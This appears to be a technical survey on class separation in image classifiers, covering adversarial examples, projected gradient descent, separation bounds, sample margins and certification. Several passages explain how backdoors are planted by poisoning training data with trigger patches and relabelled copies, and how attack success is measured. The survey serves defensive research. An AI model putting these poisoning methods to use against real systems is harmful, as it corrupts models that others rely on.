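# Measures of Class Separation in Adversarial Robustness and Backdoor Defence

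## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the two kinds of attack

In machine learning, class separation is the distance between groups of inputs that carry different labels. Security researchers study it because when two classes are close together, an attacker can move an input from one to the other with a small change. Two kinds of attack rely on such changes. In an adversarial attack, the attacker alters one input, usually too faintly for a person to notice. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses one fixed pattern, such as a sticker, to make the classifier give many different inputs a label the attacker has chosen. Distance can be defined in several ways, and researchers have not agreed on one. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how properties of data affect resistance to adversarial attack, and found no standard way to measure separation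 in concrete datasets.

### Scores, boundaries and representations

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, 150,528 numbers in all, and researchers usually scale each number to lie between 0 (dark) and 1 (full intensity). The label is the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as

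C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where F(x) = softmax(Z(x)).

Z(x) is the list of raw scores, or logits. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and bird become roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label, but it changes the gap between the top two scores.

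During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights inside this function to lower a loss over a set of labelled images. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Three image collections recur in this literature: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

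Somewhere between a clear cat and a clear dog, the two scores are equal. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's two highest class scores tie. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives each pair of classes *i* and *j* its own boundary, where their two scores tie; only the stretches on which no third class scores higher separate one label from another. If the scores were linear functions of the pixels, each such boundary would be flat, because setting two linear scores equal gives

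(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0,

which is the equation of a plane in many dimensions. A deep network's boundary bends, and no simple formula gives its position, so even the distance from one image to the boundary has to come from a search or an approximation.

A network's layers turn an image's pixels into scores. In the basic design, each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The outputs are the layer's activations, and the activations an image produces at a given layer are its internal representation there. The digit classifier attacked in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) converts 784 pixel values into 512 activations in the last hidden layer, and then into 10 scores. Each image is therefore a point in both pixel space and a 512-dimensional space of activations, and the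 distance between two images can differ greatly between these spaces. For example, two photographs of one dog from different angles may differ at nearly every pixel and still have similar representations.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave a reason to think of the representation as a space rather than a list of separate detectors. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then those that most strongly activated a random combination of units, and found that the images within each group shared recognisable content. The logits are linear in the activations of the last hidden layer, so the boundary between two classes is flat in that layer's space, even if it is curved in pixel space.

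### Four ways to size a change

To say how small a change is, one needs a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes v = x′ − x into a single number. The general formula is ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Researchers use four versions:

- L0 is the number of entries that changed. It does not follow from the formula directly. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed.
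- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

A 224 by 224 colour image can be changed a lot in a few pixels or slightly in all of them. An example of the first is a 14 by 14 pixel patch in which every value moves across the whole range, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *Model Orthogonalization*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues, found that a pattern equivalent to about this many pixels was enough to make a normally trained ImageNet classifier label most turtles as birds. An example of the second is moving every value in the image by 8/255, about 3% of the range, which is a standard limit in tests of adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10.

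The patch covers 196 pixels, so it changes 588 colour values by 1 each. Its L1 size is 588 and its L2 size is √588. The faint change has an L1 size of 150,528 × 8/255 and an L2 size of √150,528 × 8/255.

| Norm | Patch, 14 × 14 | Faint change, 8/255 everywhere | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 196 | 50,176 | Faint change, 256 times |
| L1 | 588 | 4,722 | Faint change, 8 times |
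| L2 | 24.2 | 12.2 | Patch, 2 times |
| L-infinity | 1 | 0.031 | Patch, 32 times |

Which change is smaller depends on the distance used. Their L2 sizes are similar, and a 7 by 7 patch at full intensity would have almost exactly the same L2 size as the faint change. The two outer rows of the table matter more for security. A classifier that withstood every change within 8/255 could still fail on the patch, whose L-infinity size is 32 times that limit, and a classifier that withstood every patch of 196 pixels could still fail on the faint change. Carlini and Wagner state that no distance of this kind measures perceptual similarity perfectly, so human vision does not settle which change is smaller either.

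Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in some papers and from 0 to 1 in others, so a limit of "8" in one paper can be the same as "8/255" in another.

### Changes for one image

To make an adversarial example, an attacker slightly changes a correctly classified input so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r*, in L2, such that the classifier gives *x* + *r* the label *l* and all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. They solved this approximately, and for every network and sample they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original.

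Random noise is far less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters much more than its size in this case, so random noise is a poor test of how near the decision boundary is.

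The search by Szegedy and colleagues is a targeted attack because it fixes the wrong label in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner point out that the untargeted version amounts to running the targeted attack once for each wrong label and keeping the closest result.

Most later work turns the problem round: it fixes a maximum size and searches within it for the change that raises the loss most. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defence. It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the image and repeats the step

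xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that is past the limit back to the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255.

Adversarial training uses this attack during training. Its aim is to find the weights θ that solve

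min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ ranges over the permitted changes and E is the average over the data. In practice the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered images. For an L-infinity limit the permitted changes form a box around each image, and the whole box should end up on the correct side of the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues illustrate the cost with a drawing in which a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the boxes around them, so that only a much more winding line will do. Small networks could not produce such a boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label.

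Clean accuracy is the share of test samples that a model classifies correctly without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation an attack finds within a given limit. This measurement is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a weak attack can miss perturbations that a stronger one would find. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a limit of 8/255, its measured robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

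For this reason evaluators now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench reports its results. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models on that leaderboard at the 8/255 limit. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

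### Changes that work on many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether one small perturbation could change the label of any image it was added to. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that takes that image to the decision boundary, then projects the total back within the size limit. With an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the resulting perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. The method does not choose the new labels, but when the team mapped the label changes in one network, most images had moved to a few dominant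 classes.

A trigger is a pattern or transformation that, applied to many inputs, makes the classifier give them a chosen label. It may be plainly visible, as long as a person would still recognise the original object. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, describe the simplest case, a patch, with a mask *m* and a pattern *δ*:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ.

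The symbol ⊙ means multiplication value by value. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image; where it is 0, the image is unchanged; and values in between blend the two. The change to the pixels, m ⊙ (δ − x), varies with the image but the mask does not, so the size of a patch trigger usually means the size of its mask. Some triggers work on images of every class, while others need only move images of one class, the victim class, to one target class.

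A backdoor is a classifier's response to a trigger. An injected backdoor is one that an attacker has added, usually by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues did this by copying some of the training images, adding the trigger to the copies, giving them the label they wanted and training the network on the enlarged set. On MNIST, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough. For all 90 pairs of digits they tried, the poisoned network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With traffic signs, stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower made the poisoned networks classify 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images, so a buyer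 who tested the model on clean images would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

The method has barely changed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) places a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabels those images as class 0. Subtler variants include clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists attacks that insert malicious code into the training program or alter the weights directly.

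The usual measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. A careful test excludes images that already belong to the target class, because in a test set with ten equal classes, including them would give a trigger with no effect a success rate of about 10%.

Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples, which they compared to bugs in a benign model, from backdoors, which somebody has to install. Natural backdoors share features of both. A natural backdoor is a small trigger, like an installed one, but it works on a model nobody has tampered with. Tao, Wang and their co-authors found at least one in each of the 56 normally trained models they examined. Anyone with access to the model and a few sample images can look for one without touching the training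 data.

An adversarial attack needs to move only one image across the decision boundary, while a backdoor trigger must move most of a class across it with the same change. A class may contain a few images close to the boundary that are easy to attack individually, and still be hard to move as a whole. Any claim about separation must therefore specify what the distance is measured between. It can be measured between data points with different labels, from a single sample to the boundary, from a whole class to the boundary, or between the network's representations of different classes. Distances between data points need no classifier, and distances between representations need a network but no decision boundary. Distances to the boundary are defined only for a particular trained model. Which of these distances limits which attack, and does a large value of one guarantee a large value of another?

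## How far apart classes lie in the data

To measure the distance between classes in the data themselves, take two images with different labels, measure how far apart they are in some norm, repeat this for every such pair and keep the smallest result. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, based a condition on this number. A dataset is r-separated if any two samples with different labels are at least 2r apart:

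min ‖x − x′‖ ≥ 2r, with x in class i, x′ in class j and i ≠ j.

The factor of 2 arises because an attacker who can move any image by up to r can bring two images to the same point only if they start within 2r of each other. A classifier gives that point one label, so if the images belong to different classes, it must get at least one of them wrong.

### Distances in four image collections

Yang and colleagues measured separation in L-infinity distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes made from part of ImageNet). For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

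| Dataset | Attack radius ε | Minimum, train to train | Minimum, test to train | Train to train, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every minimum distance is larger than 2ε, so all four datasets are r-separated at the radii that researchers normally test. The CIFAR-10 figure means that any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one colour value. Yang and colleagues describe the separations as 3 to 7 times the attack radius, although their figures for Restricted ImageNet give 36 times. SVHN is closest to the threshold, with a minimum distance of 0.094 and a 2ε of 0.062.

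The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another pair of very similar images has different labels because one label is plainly wrong. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images. In Restricted ImageNet, three photographs appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other images are very noisy. If even one such duplicate stays in, the minimum distance between classes is zero and the dataset is not r-separated for any positive r.

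Minimum separation is so sensitive that it is easy to report inconsistently. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists the minimum separation of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, as 0 in L0, L1 and L2 and 0.067 in L-infinity. These figures cannot all describe the same set of images, because two images at distance zero in one norm are identical and so are at distance zero in every norm.

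### Why a robust classifier exists

Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are r-separated, some classifier labels every sample correctly and keeps the label correct when an attacker moves the sample by up to r. The proof constructs this classifier. For each class *i*, define a score

f(x)ᵢ = dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾) / r,

where X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all members of the class and dist is the distance to the nearest one. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score, which is the nearest class.

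The proof depends on how fast these scores can change. A function is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if

|f(x)ᵢ − f(x′)ᵢ| ≤ L · dist(x, x′)

for every class *i* and every x′ within r of x. A small L means that no score changes quickly near x. The argument then has three steps.

1. Moving a point by some distance cannot change its distance to a class by more than that. By the triangle inequality, dist(x, X⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ dist(x, x′) + dist(x′, X⁽ⁱ⁾), and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. Dividing by r shows that *f* is locally Lipschitz with L = 1/r.
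2. Let x be a sample of class *y*. Its score for *y* is 0, because x is itself a member of that class. Its score for any other class *j* is at least 2r/r = 2.
3. Move x to x′, at most r away. By step 1, no score changes by more than 1, so f(x′)ⱼ ≥ 1 ≥ f(x′)ᵧ.

The correct class therefore still has the lowest score if the move is smaller than r. If the move is exactly r, both scores can equal 1 and the classes tie. The CIFAR-10 training images have r = 0.106. If an attack moves a training image of a dog by 0.031, the altered image is at most 0.031 from the nearest training image of a dog and at least 0.181 from the nearest training image of any other class.

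Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and some researchers had argued that this loss was unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues supported that view with an artificial dataset. Its first feature is the class label, flipped with a small probability, and its other features follow bell curves centred on r for one class and −r for the other. Yang and colleagues replied that the centres of these classes are 2r apart but the classes overlap, because bell curves have no edge, so the data are not r-separated. The impossibility result of Tsipras and colleagues also requires perturbations of at least 2r, far larger than those in image tests. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to the task.

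To check that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier, they trained some with the test images included. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 training images alone gave robust accuracy of about 93% on those images and 43.5% on the test images. Clean test accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% for a network trained without adversarial training.

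Yang and colleagues also estimated how fast each network's outputs change near the test images. The average was 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for the best version of TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the outputs for an image and for its perturbed copy. A lower estimate did not always come with higher robust accuracy. On a small MNIST network, doubling the weight of the TRADES penalty lowered the estimate from 7.8 to 2.9 but also lowered robust accuracy from 96.7% to 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network relies less on particular training images, raised the robust accuracy of the best TRADES version from 48.6% to 52.3%. It also cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 43 to 26 points.

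### Why it may be hard to learn

Step 2 of the proof assumes that X⁽ʸ⁾ contains every image that could belong to the class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. Even if the classes are r-separated, a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any dog there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns the full support of the distribution while their table concerns samples. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets.

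This evidence is weak because CIFAR-10 also meets the theorem's condition when its labels are assigned at random. The minimum separation is then 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both above the required 0.062. An accurate and robust classifier on these images therefore exists for random labels too, even though no training method could learn to predict random labels for new images. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is also almost the same for real labels (0.479) and random ones (0.476). Much of the separation in CIFAR-10 exists because any two of its images are far apart in L-infinity, whatever they show.

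Park and colleagues added a condition on the distance between samples of the same class. They call a dataset R-clustered if any two samples of one class are at most 2R apart, where 2R is the clustering factor, and R-aligned if it is also r-separated with r > R. On aligned data, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image, is always right, because some training image of the correct class lies within 2R and every image of another class is at least 2r away. This is the classifier from the proof, except that it uses the training sample instead of the full class.

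None of the five datasets measured is aligned. The L-infinity clustering factor was 1.0, the largest possible distance, for every class. The table gives the L2 distances and the share of test images that the nearest-neighbour classifier got right. STL10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Minimum separation, L2 | Largest distance within a class, L2 | Accuracy, L2 | Accuracy, L-infinity |
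|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.40 | 16.2 | 96.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 51.7 | 35.5% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 52.5 | 17.6% | 4.5% |
| STL10 | 15.25 | 145.0 | 28.0% | 11.3% |

Nearest-neighbour accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was 21.2% in L-infinity. (The main table in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* lists the corresponding error rates as "accuracy"; the figures here come from the paper's appendix.) STL10 has a larger minimum separation than CIFAR-10 in both norms, but its nearest-neighbour accuracy is lower and, in L-infinity, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

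Park and colleagues' measurements are not enough to establish their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is intrinsic to the input space. Alignment is sufficient for nearest-neighbour accuracy but not necessary: MNIST fails the condition by a wide margin in L2, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier is still right 96.9% of the time, because it needs only one close training image of the correct class, not a compact class. The failure of nearest neighbours in pixel space also does not rule out other classifiers. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks exceed 90% clean accuracy, while nearest neighbours stay below 40%. The theorem of Yang and colleagues still holds, but the accuracies show that knowing the training images and the pixel distances is not enough to build the classifier it describes.

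*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies how many samples are needed to learn a linear classifier when some flat boundary classifies every sample correctly and robustly at radius r. Let *n* be the number of training samples and *d* the number of features. If the data's diameter is at most a fixed multiple of the margin, a standard margin-maximising algorithm has an expected clean error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension. But for every learning algorithm there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. The extra factor of d can be large, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Robust learning is harder here because a boundary with no slack has to be located exactly, and only samples close to the margin help to locate it.

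If a flat boundary is robust at radius r + γ and the learner only needs robustness at r, the expected robust error is at most of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend on the dimension. It requires one flat boundary with room on both sides, and the distances between pairs of images do not show whether such a boundary exists, so the bound may not apply to real image datasets even though their separation is well above 2ε.

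Network size may be a further obstacle. Xiong and colleagues describe a result by Li and colleagues on ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. To be robust on new data, these networks may have to grow exponentially in size with the dimension of the data, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

### Measures that allow for a few close pairs

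A single duplicate can set the minimum distance to zero, but it costs a classifier almost no accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, defined a measure that reflects this. For two classes M₋ and M₊, the separation function is

S(ε) = inf { P(E) : dist(M₋ \ E, M₊ \ E) ≥ ε },

the smallest share of the data that one must remove before the rest of the two classes are at least ε apart. For SVHN, removing three training images, 0.004% of the total, raises the minimum distance from 0 to 0.094.

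Głuch and Urbanke showed that the separation function also gives the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve, which at radius ε is S(2ε). If we remove every sample on which an attack on a given classifier succeeds, the remaining samples from different classes must be at least 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between two of them would be within ε of both, and the classifier would have to give it two labels. The removed share is therefore at least S(2ε). A classifier reaches this value if we remove the smallest set of samples that leaves the two classes at least 2ε apart, and it labels every point by the nearer of the remaining classes. r-separation is the case in which nothing has to be removed.

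Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute the lowest error for a real dataset. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They set the cost of pairing two images from different classes to 0 if the images are within 2β of each other, where β is the attacker's limit, and to 1 otherwise. For two equally common classes,

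transport cost = 1 − 2 × (lowest possible robust error).

With *k* images in each class, the computation finds as many close pairs as possible without using any image twice. Each pair forces at least one error, so *m* pairs give a robust error of at least *m*/(2*k*). By the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem in graph theory, some classifier achieves exactly this bound when *m* is as large as possible. For instance, if at most 200 such pairs could be formed from 2,000 images of each class, the lowest possible robust error would be 200/4,000, or 5%.

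Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of two classes, numbers 3 and 7, in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In L-infinity the bound was almost always zero until the attacker's limit, β, reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn any two images into the same one. In L2 the bound rose gradually, and adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound by a margin that grew with the limit. The L2 limit at which the best possible classifier was reduced to guessing was by far the largest on CIFAR-10, which Bhagoji and colleagues took to mean that its classes are better separated. Part of the difference must come from CIFAR-10 images having about four times as many values as the others. Yet adversarial training stopped converging at a lower limit on CIFAR-10 (1.5) than on MNIST (3.8) or Fashion-MNIST (4.8).

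Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, also derived the lowest robust error for two classes from a transport cost, and found the best classifiers for several simple one-dimensional distributions. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also used matching to compute the optimal attack. With more than two classes, the neighbourhoods of three or more images can share a point, so considering pairs of images is not enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) records these larger overlaps in a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two nodes, and finds the lowest loss by linear programming.

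Like measurements of r-separation, all these calculations on real data cover only a finite set of images. More images from the same source could include closer pairs, so a lowest error of zero on a sample does not establish that a robust classifier exists for the whole distribution.

When classes overlap, accuracy and robustness can trade off even for the best possible classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two normally distributed classes with the same spread. An attacker who can change each feature by up to β (an L-infinity limit) can erase the class difference in every feature whose class means lie within β of their midpoint. Suppose one feature has class means of 2 and −2, another hundred have class means of 0.2 and −0.2, and all have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. By their formulas, the most accurate classifier uses all 101 features and makes 0.23% errors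 on clean data, but 10.2% under an attack of 0.2 per feature. The most robust classifier uses only the first feature and makes 2.3% errors on clean data and 3.6% under the same attack.

A trained network can also be far from the best classifier its data allow. For nine ImageNet classes, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates how many dimensions the natural images of each class spread over, and does the same for the inputs that a standard network, ResNet-50, assigns to that class at a target confidence of 0.8. The natural images of a class spread over about 20 dimensions, while the inputs assigned to it spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available. The network had a clean accuracy of 76.5% and a robust accuracy of zero.

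## The distance from one sample to the decision boundary

The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but ordinary training does not produce one. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained a network that labelled 89.24% of the test images correctly, but none under an attack limited to 8/255. That limit is about a seventh of the smallest distance between training images with different labels. The images are therefore much closer to this network's decision boundary than to images with other labels. The sample margin measures the distance from an image to that boundary.

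### Margins in the input and in the scores

The sample margin of an image x with label y is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that takes x across the decision boundary:

m(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ such that fⱼ(x + δ) = fᵧ(x + δ) for some j ≠ y.

Here fⱼ(x) is the score of class *j*, usually its logit. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as having a margin of zero.

The targeted margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the network assign x to one particular other class *t*. The smallest of an image's targeted margins equals its sample margin, but the others can be much larger. A photograph of a cat may need only a faint change to be classified as a dog but a large one to be classified as a truck. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* instead uses the distance to the nearest point where the scores for *y* and *t* tie. The targeted margin is larger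 than this distance if a third class scores higher at that point.

*Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) defines the dataset margin as the smallest sample margin in a dataset. If the samples are correctly classified, it is at most half the minimum separation between classes. This is because a straight line between two samples with different labels must cross the decision boundary, and the crossing point is at least as far from each sample as that sample's margin. For the CIFAR-10 training images, this upper limit is 0.106 in L-infinity. The separation does not set a lower limit, because a network's boundary can be right next to a sample however far apart the classes are.

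The output margin is the gap between a sample's score for its own class and its highest score for any other class. One pass through the network gives it exactly, but it is not a distance between images. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and bird, a cat image has an output margin of 1. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the output margin from 1 to 10 and the softmax probability of "cat" from 0.705 to 0.99995. Scores that were tied are still tied, so the boundary does not move and no sample margin changes.

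Distances measured in the last hidden layer have a similar weakness. In that layer, a sample's distance to the boundary between its top two classes is the gap between their scores divided by ‖w₁ − w₂‖, the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. Weinstein, Fine and Hel-Or (2020), in *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network can increase this distance just by scaling up its activations, so their training method accounts for the largest activation norm in each batch of images.

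### A first-order estimate

To turn a score gap into a distance, one must know how fast the gap changes as the image changes. Let g(x) = fᵧ(x) − fⱼ(x) be the gap between the correct class and class *j*, and let a = ∇fᵧ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x) be its gradient. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + a · δ,

so the two classes tie when a · δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of a given size can achieve:

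|a · δ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. Some change always reaches equality, which gives the estimate in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*:

distance to the tie ≈ |g(x)| / ‖a‖_q.

The best L2 change is proportional to the gradient. The best L-infinity change moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The best L1 change alters only the pixel value with the largest gradient.

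Suppose the gap is 2 and its gradient has an L2 norm of 4 and an L1 norm of 50. The estimated margins are 2/4 = 0.5 in L2 and 2/50 = 0.04 in L-infinity. If the scores were linear, an L-infinity attack limited to 8/255 (0.031) would narrowly fail. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.04 is an L2 change of 2.2, so the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the boundary is more than four times as large in L2 as the smallest L2 perturbation that does. Doubling all the scores doubles the gap and both gradient norms, so the estimates don't change.

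The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest. If a third class trails by 3 instead of 2, but that gap has a gradient norm of 10, the estimated L2 distance to it is only 0.3. A full estimate therefore needs a gradient for every other class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes.

The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it can be very inaccurate where the scores flatten out. For example, if a two-class network has a logit gap of 10 that falls at a constant rate of 20 per unit of L2 distance, the true margin is 0.5, and the formula gives exactly that. But when the formula is applied to the same network's softmax probabilities, the estimate rises to about 550, although the boundary has not moved. The gap between the probabilities is 0.9999, but its gradient norm is only 0.0018 because both probabilities are almost constant near the image. Weinstein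 and colleagues warn that in highly non-linear networks the approximation quickly loses accuracy away from the boundary.

### Upper bounds from attacks

Computing the exact distance is impractical for large networks. In a ReLU network, the class scores are linear in the input once we fix which units are active, so the nearest point where two scores tie is then easy to find. But if 300 units can switch within the region of interest, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 10⁹⁰. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that deciding exactly whether any change within a limit alters the label is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. Programs that compute exact answers can take time exponential in the size of the network.

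Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, applies the first-order estimate repeatedly:

1. Compute the score gap and its gradient for every other class at the current image.
2. Pick the class with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Move the image by that distance in the direction that closes the gap.
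4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise start again from the new image.

The version in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) keeps the original overshoot of 0.02, a small extra push past the boundary. The Carlini and Wagner attack instead minimises the size of the change plus a constant *c* times a penalty for not yet fooling the network. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) describes how the choice of *c* trades a smaller change against a higher chance of success. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, also repeats the linear approximation to find a nearby point on the boundary.

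The sample margin is no larger than the smallest alteration known to fool the network, and it may be smaller. If one attack succeeds with a change of 0.6 and another with 0.55, the margin is at most 0.55. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) keep the smallest change that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. They then choose small groups of attacks that come close to this result within a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model). They tested their 4,000-query L2 group on 13 defended models that they had not used to choose the groups. It matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of them, though AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries, so even a standard evaluation such as AutoAttack can overstate margins.

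### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate proves that no change below some size alters the label. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most the score gap can change per unit of L2 distance. To remove a gap of g, an attacker must move the image by at least g/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this link between output margin and certified radius. The first-order estimate has the same form but uses the slope at the image instead of the steepest slope anywhere. In the example with a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the estimated distance is 0.5, but if the gap could change by up to 20 per unit of distance elsewhere, the certified radius would be 0.1.

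Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take within the limit, then computes lower and upper bounds for every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no change within the limit can alter the label. The bounds don't account for relationships between units, which makes the intervals too wide. For example, if two units both equal the same pixel value, their difference is always zero, but with a limit of ε on that pixel, IBP gives the difference a range of −2ε to 2ε.

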